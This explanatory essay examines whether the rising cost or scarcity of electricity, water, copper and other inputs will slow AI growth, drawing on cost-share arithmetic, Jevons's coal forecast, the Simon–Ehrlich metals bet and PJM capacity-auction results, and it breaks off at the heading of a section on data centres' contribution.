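# Whether the cost of electricity, water, rare earths and other scarce inputs will limit the pace of AI growth

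## The argument that resource prices will limit the pace of AI

Artificial intelligence depends on physical resources because it needs *compute*, the computing power that developers use to train AI models on large bodies of data and then run them for users. To get it, AI companies buy specialised chips by the hundred thousand, install them in data centres, power them with electricity and cool them, usually with water. The factories that make the chips also use electricity and water, along with refined metals and industrial gases.

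According to the resource-price argument, the prices of scarce physical inputs will hold AI growth to a moderate pace. As AI companies expand, they bid up the price of power, copper or helium, which makes further expansion more expensive and slows it to a speed that workers, schools and legislatures can keep up with. People who fear a sudden upheaval have reason to hope this is right, because higher prices would slow AI without any law or agreement between rivals. Economists and energy analysts have defended parts of the argument, though seldom all of it, and they disagree about which parts are correct.

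### From the chip factory to the data centre

Most AI chips are made in East Asia. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, and two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, make much of the memory used with them. Their factories, called fabs, use a lot of electricity. TSMC used 25,000 gigawatt-hours in 2024, around 8 per cent of Taiwan's electricity, according to *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. Fabs also need ultrapure water and helium, an unreactive gas that cools the silicon wafers during manufacture.

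In *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race*, an article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, Thijs Van de Graaf (2025) lists the minerals that AI hardware needs: gallium and germanium for advanced circuitry, silicon for chips, rare earths for cooling fans and copper for the cables between servers. The tonnages are modest by world standards. Citing the International Energy Agency, he puts data centres' share of world copper and silicon demand at about 2 per cent by 2030, and their share of gallium demand at more than a tenth. He worries that refining is concentrated in China, which does 80 to 90 per cent of it for silicon, gallium and rare earths.

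A data centre's main input is electricity. Less than half of it reaches the chips, and cooling takes much of the rest, according to Epoch AI's guide *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). A liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the servers and passes its heat to a stream of water, which releases it outdoors. By the middle of 2026, AI computing drew tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York State at its peak. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. The World Economic Forum (2025) expects data centres to use 450 million gallons of water a day by 2030, up from 292 million in 2022. The power plants that supply them consume far more water, as Van de Graaf notes, so a data centre with dry cooling can still depend on a river elsewhere.

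### Five premises

The argument from these facts to a moderate pace of growth depends on five premises, and it fails if any of them is false.

1. AI growth takes more of these inputs, in rough proportion.
2. The extra demand raises their prices, or else their costs fall more slowly than the cost of computing.
3. Dearer inputs noticeably reduce investment in AI.
4. New supply and substitutes come slowly.
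5. The resulting pace is a human-scale pace, meaning change slow enough for people and institutions to adapt to it.

AI growth takes more inputs, as developers themselves report. In a 2025 report on energy, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, said that models improve predictably when developers use more computing power and electricity to train them. But inputs need not rise in strict proportion to AI growth. The economist Paul Krugman pointed out in *AI Is Power-Hungry*, an August 2025 newsletter article, that for many purposes a small, focused model performs almost as well as a giant one and uses far less electricity. Hardware also improves every year, although cheaper computing may lead people to use more of it.

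How much extra demand raises a price depends on the *elasticity of supply*, the percentage by which the quantity supplied rises when the price rises by one per cent. If the elasticity is 2, buyers who want 10 per cent more of something pay about 5 per cent more for it. If it is 0.1, they pay about double. Elasticity tends to grow with time because producers need time to build. The *lead time* is the interval between ordering a plant, machine or connection and having it in use. Until it has passed, a high price mostly determines who gets the existing supply.

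Given time, supply can respond strongly to prices. Texas had almost no battery storage on its grid in 2020. As solar farms multiplied, power at 1 p.m. became much cheaper than power in the most expensive hour of the day. Developers saw that they could profit from the difference, and by October 2025 they had installed 8.6 gigawatts of batteries (Works in Progress, *Why American data centers can't plug in*, 2026).

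The record on prices so far is mixed. Krugman found that American retail electricity prices rose at a 9 per cent annual rate over six months of 2025, four times as fast as consumer prices in general. Ostrovsky, looking at a longer period, cites work from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in which growth in a state's electricity demand was associated with lower average retail prices. Virginia, Oregon and Iowa, which have many data centres, often had smaller price increases between 2020 and 2025 than the country as a whole. This can happen because a utility that sells more power over the same wires can spread their cost over more units of electricity. Van de Graaf reports that many metal prices have spiked, but he does so directly after listing Chinese export restrictions, and a spike that follows such restrictions is poor evidence that AI demand is pushing up prices.

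The premise that supply comes slowly has better support. The median American power plant waited less than 20 months for its grid connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023, according to Works in Progress. Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025) reports that a small gas turbine takes 18 to 24 months from order to operation, and a large, more efficient plant takes 36 to 48. Substitutes can shorten the wait. The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily one input can replace another when their relative prices change. It is close to zero between electricity and everything else in a running data centre, because no amount of extra copper can replace the electricity a chip needs, but it is much higher between gas power and solar power.

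People usually leave the premise about a human-scale pace vague, but testing it requires a timescale. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University expect the economic and social effects of AI to arrive "on the timescale of decades", a phrase that Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* takes as the starting point for its commentary on them. If a shortage holds up a data centre for nine months, the delay is much shorter than that. Unless similar delays keep happening, growth then continues at its old rate from a later start.

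### Three versions, and who holds them

Writers who say resource prices will limit the pace of AI may mean that input prices will rise, that input costs will fall too slowly, or that AI companies will be unable to get the quantity they need in time at any price. Each claim requires different evidence.

Krugman comes closest to making the claim about rising prices, but his account also gives a reason to doubt that they will slow AI down. American regulators let utilities pass the cost of new capacity on to all their customers, so households pay part of the bill for data centres, which Krugman thinks effectively subsidises AI. To the extent that he is right, AI companies do not face the full price of the power they use, and the part that others pay will not restrain them. He would like data centres to bear the cost, but does not think this would end progress in AI.

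Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, is the best-known defender of the idea that costs fall too slowly. He told *The Economist* that the stronger AI gets, "the more the weaknesses of the other factors bind you", a remark his blog, Marginal Revolution, carried in *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off*. This can happen without any price rising, as long as one input improves very quickly and its complements, the things it has to work with, do not. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* gives a toy example of an economy that writes think-pieces and constructs buildings, in which AI makes the writing a hundred times faster. If people still want both in the same proportions, nearly all the workers move to construction, and the economy roughly doubles in size instead of growing a hundredfold.

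Energy is only one of the constraints Cowen lists, however. *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (Cowen, 2025) gives far more space to drug regulators, university committees and colleagues who dislike AI than to power stations. Cowen expects AI to add half a percentage point to annual economic growth, a number he calls "very much a guess". New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) describes a June 2026 keynote in which he still expected growth to rise from about 2 per cent to about 2.5, with "human bottlenecks" limiting the increase. Cowen could therefore be right about the pace of AI even if resource prices have almost nothing to do with it.

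Most of the recent alarm is about quantity. A *bottleneck* is the input whose limited supply determines how much anyone can produce at a given time, and many people in the industry think theirs is electricity. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a 2025 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports waits of up to seven years for power in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market. Developers there care far more about how soon they can get electricity than about its price. In *What Happens If AI Hits An Energy Wall?*, Krugman asked whether companies would "hit the brakes" on investment once they found that they could not power their data centres. Madison Mills's Axios article *Power is probably the forever bottleneck* (2026) takes its title from a Goldman Sachs banker's description of power in October 2026.

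Van de Graaf, a political scientist at Ghent University, also belongs mostly in this group. He expects supplies of electricity and chips to determine how fast AI grows, and he treats minerals chiefly as something a government can withhold. He also describes *rationing*, sharing out a scarce input by queue, licence, quota or order instead of by price. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and now admits only those that meet strict efficiency rules. In Dublin, the company that runs the grid stopped accepting new data centres in 2022 unless they had their own electricity supply. He is less worried about the world as a whole, where AI accounts for less than a tenth of this decade's growth in electricity demand.

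Epoch AI is the main proponent of the view that power will not decisively limit AI growth, a slight change from its earlier emphasis. In 2024 its *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* named power as the constraint likely to bind first, ahead of chip manufacturing. By December 2025 its researchers expected power shortages to delay construction by months rather than years. They assumed that American AI would need 100 gigawatts by 2030 and examined how that could be supplied. Two of the three big turbine makers plan to produce more than 200 gigawatts of gas turbines by then. Five years of building solar farms at the 2024 rate would give data centres the equivalent of 40 gigawatts of steady supply. The researchers also cite a study which found that the existing grid could carry about 76 gigawatts more if data centres cut their annual consumption by 0.25%, with all the cuts made at times of peak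 demand. Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in the matter, also rejects the view that the United States cannot build fast enough.

Epoch's total shows what is possible, but nobody has a plan to deliver it. Epoch acknowledges that turbine makers sell to the whole world and to many industries besides AI. CSIS finds effectively no spare capacity on the country's existing grid, while Epoch finds plenty, because they are counting different hours. CSIS is right about the hottest afternoon or the coldest morning of the year, which grid planners build for. In most other hours much of the equipment is idle, and in Texas 42 per cent of it is idle half the time. How much of this capacity AI can use depends largely on whether data centres will agree to cut back for a few dozen hours a year. Google has agreed to do so in Indiana and Tennessee, but technology companies and data-centre operators fought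 a similar proposal from PJM, the largest American grid operator.

The newest figures don't fully support either side. Goldman's report, as Mills summarises it, still puts the median time from application to operation at roughly five years, which favours the pessimists. It also counts 86 projects cancelled or significantly delayed since January 2026, and links 76 of those to local opposition. That opposition limits growth, but it has little to do with the price of electricity.

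### The cost-share rule

How much should a dearer input matter to a company deciding whether to build? A short rule gives a first answer. An input's *cost share* is the fraction of a product's total cost that goes on that input, and

rise in total cost (%) ≈ cost share × rise in the input's price (%).

If flour makes up a tenth of the cost of a loaf and its price goes up by half, the loaf costs about 5 per cent more to make.

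For AI the useful case is the H100, a chip from Nvidia that data centres have bought in very large numbers. Epoch AI, in its piece on the Iran war, puts the electricity for one H100 at about $1,000 a year at American prices. The same chip rents for roughly $2 an hour, which comes to over $15,000 a year. Suppose the price of power doubles. The owner pays another $1,000, or about 6 to 7 per cent of the rental income. At ten times the old price the extra bill is $9,000, about 60 per cent of the income. (Rental income includes the owner's profit, so electricity's share of actual costs is somewhat higher than its share of income.)

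These numbers weaken the premise that higher input prices noticeably reduce investment, at least for electricity. How far purchases fall depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which buyers cut back when the price rises by one per cent. If the elasticity were one, a value chosen only for illustration, a doubled power price passed on in full to customers would leave the world with about 6 per cent less compute than it would otherwise have had. According to Ostrovsky, data centres' power requirements have been doubling roughly every year, and an industry growing at that rate would make up that shortfall in five weeks. Even the tenfold price would set it back only about eight months.

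Chip factories are even less exposed to electricity prices. TSMC spent about $3 billion on electricity in 2024, under 3 per cent of its revenue, and Epoch AI estimates that power prices in Asia would have to rise well over tenfold to threaten production. Nvidia, which buys the finished chips, has a gross margin of 70 to 75 per cent and could easily absorb a doubling of TSMC's power costs.

Rising electricity prices threaten new data centres more than existing ones. Once a company has paid for its chips, it will keep running them as long as they earn more than they cost to run. On the H100 figures, electricity would have to become about fifteen times more expensive to use up all the rental income. A company that has not yet built a data centre can decide not to. Epoch's researchers acknowledge that a 10 to 20 per cent rise in total costs might be enough to stop some planned projects, particularly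 among smaller cloud companies with weak finances. By their figures, the chips in a frontier data centre cost about ten times as much as the power, so tripling the price of power would add up to 18 per cent to their combined cost. The researchers are right that power would still be much cheaper than chips, but the increase could stop the financially weakest companies from building.

### When input costs fall

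The same arithmetic applies to an input that gets cheaper. If electricity were free, the owner of an H100 would save only the same 6 to 7 per cent. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI's own output: software is about 2 per cent of the American economy, so even if AI made all software free, the economy would get a boost far short of infinite growth.

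Falling costs can nonetheless speed up AI growth or slow it. If chips, power and cooling all get cheaper together and quickly, the same budget buys twice the compute, then four times, and resource prices speed up AI. If one of them lags, its share of the total grows until it dominates. Suppose again that an H100 accounts for $15,000, all of it treated as cost, with $1,000 for electricity and $14,000 for everything else. If the cost of everything else halves every two years while the electricity for the same amount of computing stays at $1,000, then after eight years the $14,000 has shrunk to $875 and electricity is more than half of the total. Even if everything else then became free, the cost of computing would not fall by half again. Electricity would limit further savings even though its price had not risen.

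That has not happened so far, because the electricity needed for a given calculation is falling too. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that hardware efficiency improves by roughly 40 per cent a year. This halves the energy per calculation about every two years, the same rate at which everything else fell in the example, so electricity's share would stay the same. The trend could continue for a long time before reaching the limits set by physics. Chicago Booth reports an estimate that today's chips use about 50 quintillion times the theoretical minimum energy for each token, the unit of text a language model processes at one step. Engineers may meet practical obstacles long before they approach that minimum. The claim that costs fall too slowly is therefore a forecast that some input will stop improving while the others continue, and anyone who makes it ought to specify which input.

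### Where the rule stops working

Hulten's theorem is a formal version of the cost-share rule for whole economies. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) gives an example in which a technology that accounts for 20 per cent of all spending becomes 10 per cent less productive, and total output falls by about 2 per cent. The result holds for small changes and in the long run, after everybody has adjusted.

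Cost shares don't reliably predict the effect of large or sudden price changes, because the shares themselves change. If the price of power rose tenfold, electricity would make up about 42 per cent of the H100's costs, and a further 1 per cent rise would hurt about six times as much as the first 1 per cent did. *The Macroeconomic Cost of Network Impedance* (2026) models 174 American industries and finds that in 86 per cent of them the elasticity of substitution between inputs is below one, so an input that becomes scarce takes up a growing share of costs. In the model, losses from bad shocks therefore exceed gains from equally large good ones, and random shocks that average out to zero still lower productivity by 2.3 per cent a year. *Rigidity and default in production networks* (2026) finds that even a sector with a tiny share of the economy can do substantial damage when firms carry costly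 debt and have to commit themselves before they know what shocks are coming. Those conditions apply to companies that borrow heavily to buy chips before they have secured the power to run them.

The rule fails when an input is unavailable at any price, because a small cost share only limits the harm from high prices. An H100 without electricity earns nothing, so its owner loses $15,000 of income for lack of $1,000 of power. Goldman Sachs draws the same contrast for the whole industry in an investment paper that Fortune (2026) reported in May. It finds that chip designers, memory makers and fabs capture roughly 90 per cent of AI's profits, while the physical bottlenecks are in power generation, grid equipment, high-voltage components and cooling.

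In an ordinary market, the owner of an idle chip could get electricity by offering several times the going rate. But American grid operators connect projects first come, first served, and charge next to nothing to join the *interconnection queue*, the waiting list for power plants and large users that want to join the grid. A data centre worth billions can therefore wait for years behind a speculative project whose developer has no customers. Developers have withdrawn 72 per cent of the connection requests they have made since 2000. Works in Progress proposes auctioning the fastest places, which would let projects pay to connect sooner. Meanwhile, 62 per cent of data centres are considering generating their own power.

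## Earlier forecasts of resource limits: British coal and the 1980 metals bet

The argument that a scarce input will slow economic growth is older than AI. In 1865 William Stanley Jevons made it in *The Coal Question* about coal, which then supplied nearly all of Britain's energy. In 1980 an economist and a biologist bet $1,000 on whether metals would become more expensive as the world's population grew. Both cases bear on the premises that rising demand pushes up input prices and that supply is slow to expand.

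### A forecast of dear coal

Jevons, an English economist, worried that British coal would become expensive. He called the country's mines "literally inexhaustible" and saw no definite physical limit to their depth, but miners take the easiest seams first and then have to dig deeper, where each ton costs more to raise. He therefore expected exhaustion to take the form of a gradual rise in price. He thought manufacturers would pay double for British coal if it came from an average depth of 2,000 feet.

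To estimate how soon this might happen, Jevons worked out how fast coal use was growing. From official figures, which began only in 1854, he settled on a rate of 3.5 per cent a year. At that rate, Britain's annual consumption would rise from 83.6 million tons in 1861 to 331 million in 1901 and 2,607 million in 1961, and would total about 100 billion tons over 110 years. The best geological estimate put all the coal within 4,000 feet of the surface at 83 billion tons, and the deepest mine at the time went down about 2,500 feet.

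He concluded that growth at this rate could not last. He expected the slowdown to be noticeable within a century, and the cost of fuel to rise enough, "perhaps within a lifetime", to damage British industry. A larger reserve would make little difference. If demand grew by 3.5 per cent a year, 50 per cent more coal would delay exhaustion by only about twelve years, and if demand doubled every year, the delay would be seven months.

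Jevons doubted that anyone would find a better source of power than coal. He called importing coal a "commercial impossibility", since American coal would cost British manufacturers eight to twelve times as much as their own.

### What happened to British coal

At first, consumption followed Jevons's table closely. In December 1872 The Spectator pointed out that Britain had used 117.35 million tons in 1871, against the 117.9 million he had calculated. Growth then slowed, according to figures in the 1906 edition of his book. The last column below extends his 3.5 per cent rate from the first decade.

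| Decade | Average yearly output (million tons) | Growth per year since previous decade | Output at 3.5% growth (million tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1855–64 | 76 | – | 76 |
| 1865–74 | 112 | 3.9% | 108 |
| 1875–84 | 145 | 2.6% | 152 |
| 1885–94 | 173 | 1.8% | 215 |
| 1895–1904 | 214 | 2.2% | 303 |

British coal output peaked at 292 million tonnes in 1913, according to Our World in Data's *The death of UK coal in five charts* (2019). Two Royal Commissions had treated Jevons's table of rising coal consumption as a failed prophecy. A. W. Flux, who edited the 1906 edition, correctly replied that Jevons had drawn it up to show that such growth was impossible. Jevons himself guessed more loosely that consumption would be three or four times higher within half a century, and output in 1913 was just over three times that of 1864.

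The forecast was wrong about why growth would slow. Roger Fouquet (2011) studied seven centuries of British prices in *Divergences in Long Run Trends in the Prices of Energy* and found that coal tended to get cheaper after 1800, as new regions opened mines and steam engines pumped water out of deeper ones. Flux's explanation was that coal use had grown unusually fast while factories, railways and ships were switching to steam, and that its growth slowed to a more ordinary rate once most of them had switched. The same could happen to AI, so if its demand for electricity grows more slowly in 2030 than in 2026, that alone will not show that the price of electricity was responsible.

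Britain lost its industrial lead. The United States overtook it in coal output in 1899, and Jevons had warned that cheap American coal would draw the iron trade away. For this reason, Resilience's *Jevons' coal question* (2011) credits him with foreseeing the fate of the British coal industry. John Maynard Keynes called the argument "over-strained and exaggerated" in 1936, according to *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question* (2014). But the British economy kept growing long after 1913, and steam power kept spreading through the world. Expensive fuel in one country can move an industry abroad without slowing the technology, and AI computing could move more easily because chips are much easier to ship than coal.

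Substitutes eventually replaced coal in Britain, which Jevons had thought they could not do. Coal supplied about 90 per cent of British energy in 1950, less than half by 1970 and less than 3 per cent by 2023, as gas, nuclear power and renewables took over. Since 2001 Britain has imported more coal than it has mined. Its mines produced 120,000 tonnes in 2025, and the UK government's *DUKES 2026 Chapter 2* (2026) attributes the collapse in supply since 2000 to falling demand.

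### Why efficient engines burned more coal

Jevons argued that more efficient engines would increase coal use, and he called his contemporaries' common expectation that they would save coal "wholly a confusion of ideas." He gave the example of the blast furnace. If a furnace needs less coal for each ton of iron, its owner makes more profit. The profit attracts new investment, the price of iron falls, and people buy more of it. Eventually there are so many more furnaces that total coal use rises. In Scotland, coal use per ton of iron had fallen to less than a third of its former level while the iron industry's total coal use had risen tenfold, so iron output must have grown more than thirtyfold. Economists now call this increase in total use after an efficiency gain the Jevons effect, or the Jevons paradox.

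Greater efficiency does not always increase fuel use. The fuel an industry uses equals the amount of service it supplies (iron, light, motion) divided by the efficiency with which it turns fuel into that service. Suppose that fuel is the only cost and that efficiency doubles. The service now costs half as much. If people buy twice as much of it, fuel use stays the same, and it rises only if they buy more than that. For small changes, fuel use rises when demand for the service grows by a larger percentage than its cost falls, meaning that the elasticity of demand is greater than one.

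The condition is much stricter when fuel is only a small part of the cost:

fuel use rises if elasticity of demand > 1 ÷ fuel's cost share.

For the H100 chip, electricity is about 6 to 7 per cent of rental income, so the elasticity would have to be around 15. Halving the chip's electricity bill would make computing about 3 per cent cheaper, and total power use would rise only if that saving led people to more than double the computing they buy. Better energy efficiency alone will therefore probably save power, but the Jevons effect becomes plausible for AI when the whole cost of computing falls.

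*Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026), an attempt to draw up a physical balance sheet for AI, cites an estimate that the cost of running a language model of given ability fell a thousandfold between November 2021 and late 2024. Only some of the causes, such as better chips and smaller models, also reduced the energy used. Competition between suppliers cut prices without saving electricity, so any extra use that results adds to power demand. Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov believe that each tenfold cut in cost expands the market more than tenfold. Their example is the surge in use after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap model in January 2025, but one release is not enough to establish how strongly demand responds to cost.

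The British record is mixed. Between 1800 and 2010 the average person's use of lighting grew nearly 2,000-fold, according to Visualizing Energy's *Long run consumption and price of energy services in the United Kingdom*. But it also finds that, across energy services in general, greater efficiency saved energy over the long run, though less than one might expect. Jevons's Scottish example probably overstates how much efficiency raises consumption, because Victorian Britain was building railways and ships and would have wanted more iron anyway.

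Where the effect does operate, it only partly supports the resource-price argument. It supports the premise that AI growth takes more inputs, since better chips need not reduce the total demand for power. But the extra demand arises because the service has become cheaper, and a cheaper service spreads faster. Fouquet shows that the price of a fuel can differ greatly from the price of the service it provides. In 1900 electricity cost about 25 times as much as gas for the same amount of energy, and electric lamps were only seven times as efficient as gas lamps, so electric light was a luxury. By 1930 electricity still cost five times as much as gas, but electric lamps were ten times as efficient, so electric light was cheaper than gaslight and households were switching to it rapidly.

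### The bet between Simon and Ehrlich

In 1968 the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich warned in *The Population Bomb* that population growth would outrun the world's resources. The economist Julian Simon thought that high prices would lead people to find new deposits, use less and invent substitutes. In 1980 he challenged Ehrlich to choose any raw materials and a future date, and offered to bet that their inflation-adjusted prices would fall by then.

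Ehrlich and his colleagues chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. On 29 September 1980 they bought $200 worth of each on paper, a total of $1,000, and agreed to settle ten years later. The loser would pay the change in the real value of the metals. Over that decade the world's population grew by more than 800 million, but all five metals became cheaper. Tin fell from $8.72 a pound to $3.88. In October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

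Substitution explains some of the fall in prices. Glass fibre was replacing copper in long-distance telephone lines, and aluminium was replacing tin-plated steel in drinks cans. Other causes had little to do with scarcity or ingenuity. An international agreement that had propped up the price of tin collapsed in 1985, and the bet ended just as the United States was entering a recession.

Good evidence supports Simon's general point about supply. The Hoover Institution gives the example of iron ore, of which world reserves stood at 19 billion tonnes in 1950. Over the next fifty years mines produced 37.6 billion tonnes, nearly twice that amount, yet by 2000 reserves had grown to 140 billion. Reserves can grow even as ore is mined because they count only the ore that companies have found and can mine profitably, so exploration, better technology and higher prices all add to them.

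The bet itself is weaker evidence, because its outcome depended on the starting year. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), in *Luck or Skill?*, reran it for all 98 ten-year periods between 1900 and 2007. Ehrlich would have won 61 per cent of them, with an average gain of 10.5 per cent, and 59 per cent of the 25-year periods. The decade he bet on was among the 15 worst for him. Extending the original bet to 2011 would also have reversed the result. Litowitz and colleagues report that the investor Jeremy Grantham found Simon would then have lost on four of the five metals.

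These reruns do not show that metals have become steadily scarcer. Hannah Ritchie of Oxford University followed the same five metals from 1900 and found that their prices had changed little over the century, according to Marketplace (2025). Ehrlich could still win most of the decades, partly because a price rise adds more to the basket's value than a proportionally equal fall removes. If one metal doubles in price and another halves, the $200 put into each becomes $400 and $100, a combined gain of 25 per cent. The 98 periods also overlap heavily, so they contain only about ten separate decades of evidence, and the last ones end in a commodity boom.

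That boom is some evidence against the idea that high prices slow growth. Metals became expensive in the 2000s largely because China was growing so fast, and China kept growing fast while paying the higher prices.

### Copper for data centres

Litowitz and colleagues suggest that AI could be the case in which Simon's side finally loses. They put data centres' copper use at about 500,000 tons in 2024, 1.1 million in 2030 and 3 million in 2050. A large AI data centre can use up to 50,000 tons. Electric cars, renewable energy and power grids need more copper at the same time, and copper ore is getting poorer. A major new mine takes 15 to 20 years from discovery to production, whereas a new generation of AI chips arrives about every two years.

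Litowitz and colleagues' figures for data centres' copper demand are high compared with the official ones. Van de Graaf reports that the International Energy Agency forecasts data centres will account for 2 per cent of world demand in 2030. That is a little over half a million tonnes, roughly what Litowitz and colleagues say data centres used in 2024. The two estimates may count different equipment, since a data centre also needs copper in the power lines and substations that serve it. The paper also slightly overstates the share when it says 1.1 million tons would be about 4 per cent of world demand. It puts total demand at 28 million tonnes in 2025 and 42 million in 2040, which implies about 32 million in 2030 and a share of 3.4 per cent.

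Even the higher forecast would barely raise the cost of AI. The increase from 2024 to 2030 is 600,000 tons, or about 2 per cent of present world demand. If the elasticity of supply were only 0.1, a very low value, that would raise the price of copper by about 20 per cent. *Photons = Tokens* gives a range of 27 to 66 tons of copper for each megawatt of data-centre capacity. At $6 a pound, close to the highest price the paper mentions, 66 tons cost nearly $900,000. One megawatt runs about 670 H100s, if each draws 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, and together they earn around $10 million a year in rent. The copper is therefore a one-time cost of about one month's rent, and a 20 per cent price rise would add less than a week's rent. Coal was a much larger cost for Victorian industry, which burned at least five tons of it to make one ton of wrought iron from ore.

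Copper also trades on a world market, so a data-centre builder can outbid a plumber or a car maker without waiting for a new mine. A company short of electricity in Virginia can't buy it from Norway.

### Decades of evidence and a one-year doubling

Supply had time to respond in both historical cases. At 3.5 per cent a year, British coal use doubled in twenty years, which was long enough to sink new pits and build railways to them. Simon's bet ran for ten years, which gave new mines and substitutes time to appear. The power that AI uses has been doubling in about one year, so the reassuring long-run record of commodity prices is a poor guide to the first year or two of a shortage. It also doesn't cover suppliers who withhold a material on purpose, as China did before the rare-earth price spike of 2010.

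Expensive energy has slowed economies before. The oil shocks of the 1970s held back world growth for more than a decade, according to research that Fouquet cites. They started with political disruptions to supply rather than growing demand, and they affected an input that the whole economy used and could not quickly replace. Copper matters much less to AI's costs than oil did to the economy's.

AI's share of copper demand could grow if the present pace continued, because both copper forecasts assume much slower growth. The rise from 500,000 to 1.1 million tons in six years is about 14 per cent a year. Suppose instead that AI data centres draw 30 gigawatts now and double every year. In the first year they would add 30 gigawatts and need 0.8 to 2 million tons of copper at the paper's rates, which is around or above its forecast for 2030. In the fourth year they would add 240 gigawatts and need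 6 to 16 million tons, or about 23 to 57 per cent of the copper the world now uses. AI companies could not get that much simply by outbidding buyers such as plumbers, and no mine discovered today would open in time to help. But they would first have to find the electricity for four more doublings before copper became the bottleneck.

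## Electricity prices in the PJM market, 2024 to 2026

Electricity is the input AI companies worry about most, and its price has risen sharply where many of them build data centres. PJM Interconnection runs the grid for 67 million people in an area that stretches from Chicago to New Jersey and Virginia. PJM (2025) estimated that this area, which includes the Northern Virginia cluster, held about 40 per cent of American data centres. The price of guaranteed supply there rose ninefold in a single auction in July 2024 and has risen further since. If expensive power slows AI anywhere, the effect should be visible in PJM.

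### How PJM sets its prices

PJM, which owns no power plants, runs the markets in which utilities and other suppliers buy electricity for their customers. These buyers pay for energy, the electricity people use, by the megawatt-hour, which is about what an American household uses in five weeks. They pay separately for capacity, a promise that a plant will be available when demand is highest.

To set the energy price, PJM collects offers from plant owners a day ahead for each hour. It accepts the cheapest offers first until it has enough power to meet expected demand. The most expensive accepted offer sets the price, which every accepted plant receives. Where power lines are full, PJM has to run more expensive plants closer to customers, so prices differ from place to place. A second market, updated every five minutes, corrects for the difference between expected and actual demand.

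Small changes in demand can therefore have large effects on the price. Suppose a grid has 60 megawatts of nuclear power on offer at $10 per megawatt-hour, 30 of gas at $40 and 20 of oil at $150. Everyone pays $40 when customers want 88 megawatts, but if they want 92, the oil plant has to run and everyone pays $150.

A *capacity auction* is a sale in which PJM pays power plants to be available in a future year. It has five steps.

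1. PJM forecasts the highest demand in a delivery year, which runs from June to May.
2. It adds a reserve, so that supply should fall short on only one day in ten years. For 2028/29 the target is 20 per cent above peak demand.
3. Plant owners offer capacity at a price per megawatt-day, and so do customers who are willing to cut their use on request. PJM counts each plant at less than its full output, depending on how likely it is to run when the grid is under most strain.
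4. PJM compares the offers with a demand curve, along which it pays more when capacity is scarce. The point where they cross sets the price for everyone, and PJM adds a local surcharge where an area can't import enough.
5. Utilities and other suppliers pay for their customers' share of the peak and pass the cost on.

PJM normally holds its capacity auction more than three years before the delivery year, but it held the latest one only 23 months ahead. That was too late for anyone to order a large gas plant in response.

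### The auction results

The prices and totals below come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). Each total is the price multiplied by the quantity PJM bought. This overstates what customers pay, because some suppliers own plants or have long-term contracts that protect them from the auction price.

| Delivery year | Auction held | Price ($ per megawatt-day) | Total ($ billion) | Reserve obtained | Reserve target |
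|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | December 2022 | 28.92 | 2.2 | 20.4% | 17.7% |
| 2025/26 | July 2024 | 269.92 | 14.7 | 18.5% | 17.8% |
| 2026/27 | July 2025 | 329.17 | 16.1 | 18.9% | 18.6% |
| 2027/28 | December 2025 | 333.44 | 16.4 | 14.9% | 20.0% |
| 2028/29 | July 2026 | 325.00 | 16.4 | 14.7% | 20.0% |

The size of the price increase depends on the starting year, as did the outcome of Simon's bet against Ehrlich. The latest capacity price is eleven times the price for 2024/25, but about twice the price a decade earlier, before adjusting for inflation. Capacity for 2018/19 cost $164.77 per megawatt-day, or $10.9 billion in total. The jump in July 2024 had several causes. Generating capacity within the region had fallen by 5,000 megawatts, or 2.6 per cent, and PJM had adopted a stricter way of counting how much each plant contributes. The Virginia territory of the utility Dominion,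 which had arranged its own capacity outside the auction, also rejoined it, so the later totals cover more customers.

After that result, PJM agreed a price cap and a price floor with the governors of its 13 states and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the national regulator. All three auctions since then have reached the cap. In December 2025 PJM fell 6,517 megawatts short of its reliability target, the first miss since it created the auction in 2007, according to its later account. In July 2026 it fell 6,831 megawatts short. PJM (2026) points out that a shortfall doesn't mean blackouts will follow. PJM will still have 14.7 per cent more capacity than it expects to need, but it will run the grid at greater risk.

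PJM simulated the July 2026 auction without the price cap. The price rose by 71 per cent to $554.72, and to $776.69 around Chicago, and the total cost rose by $13.3 billion to $29.7 billion. PJM would have obtained 77 more megawatts, an increase of less than 0.06 per cent, which implies an elasticity of supply below 0.001. However, the simulation reused the offers that owners made under the cap, and they might have offered more capacity if they had expected higher prices. PJM also warns that a cap can reduce investment. In the December 2025 auction, about 810 megawatts went unsold because their owners wanted more than the cap allowed, according to PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Report* (2025).

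Supply has not responded much over two years either. The July 2025 auction attracted nearly 2,700 megawatts from new plants and improvements to old ones, a result PJM (2025) announced under the headline "Supply Responds to Price Signal", but the forecast of peak demand had risen by twice as much. The next auction brought in 774 megawatts of new, improved or reopened capacity, and the one after that 525. At $325 per megawatt per day, those 525 megawatts earn about $62 million a year, or 0.4 per cent of the $16.4 billion. Nearly all the rest goes to plants that already existed and to customers who agree to cut their use. The cuts these customers offered also shrank. *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows* (Howland, 2026) quotes Julia Hoos of the consultancy Aurora Energy, who concluded that "the current system doesn't work to bring online new capacity".

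### How much data centres contributed

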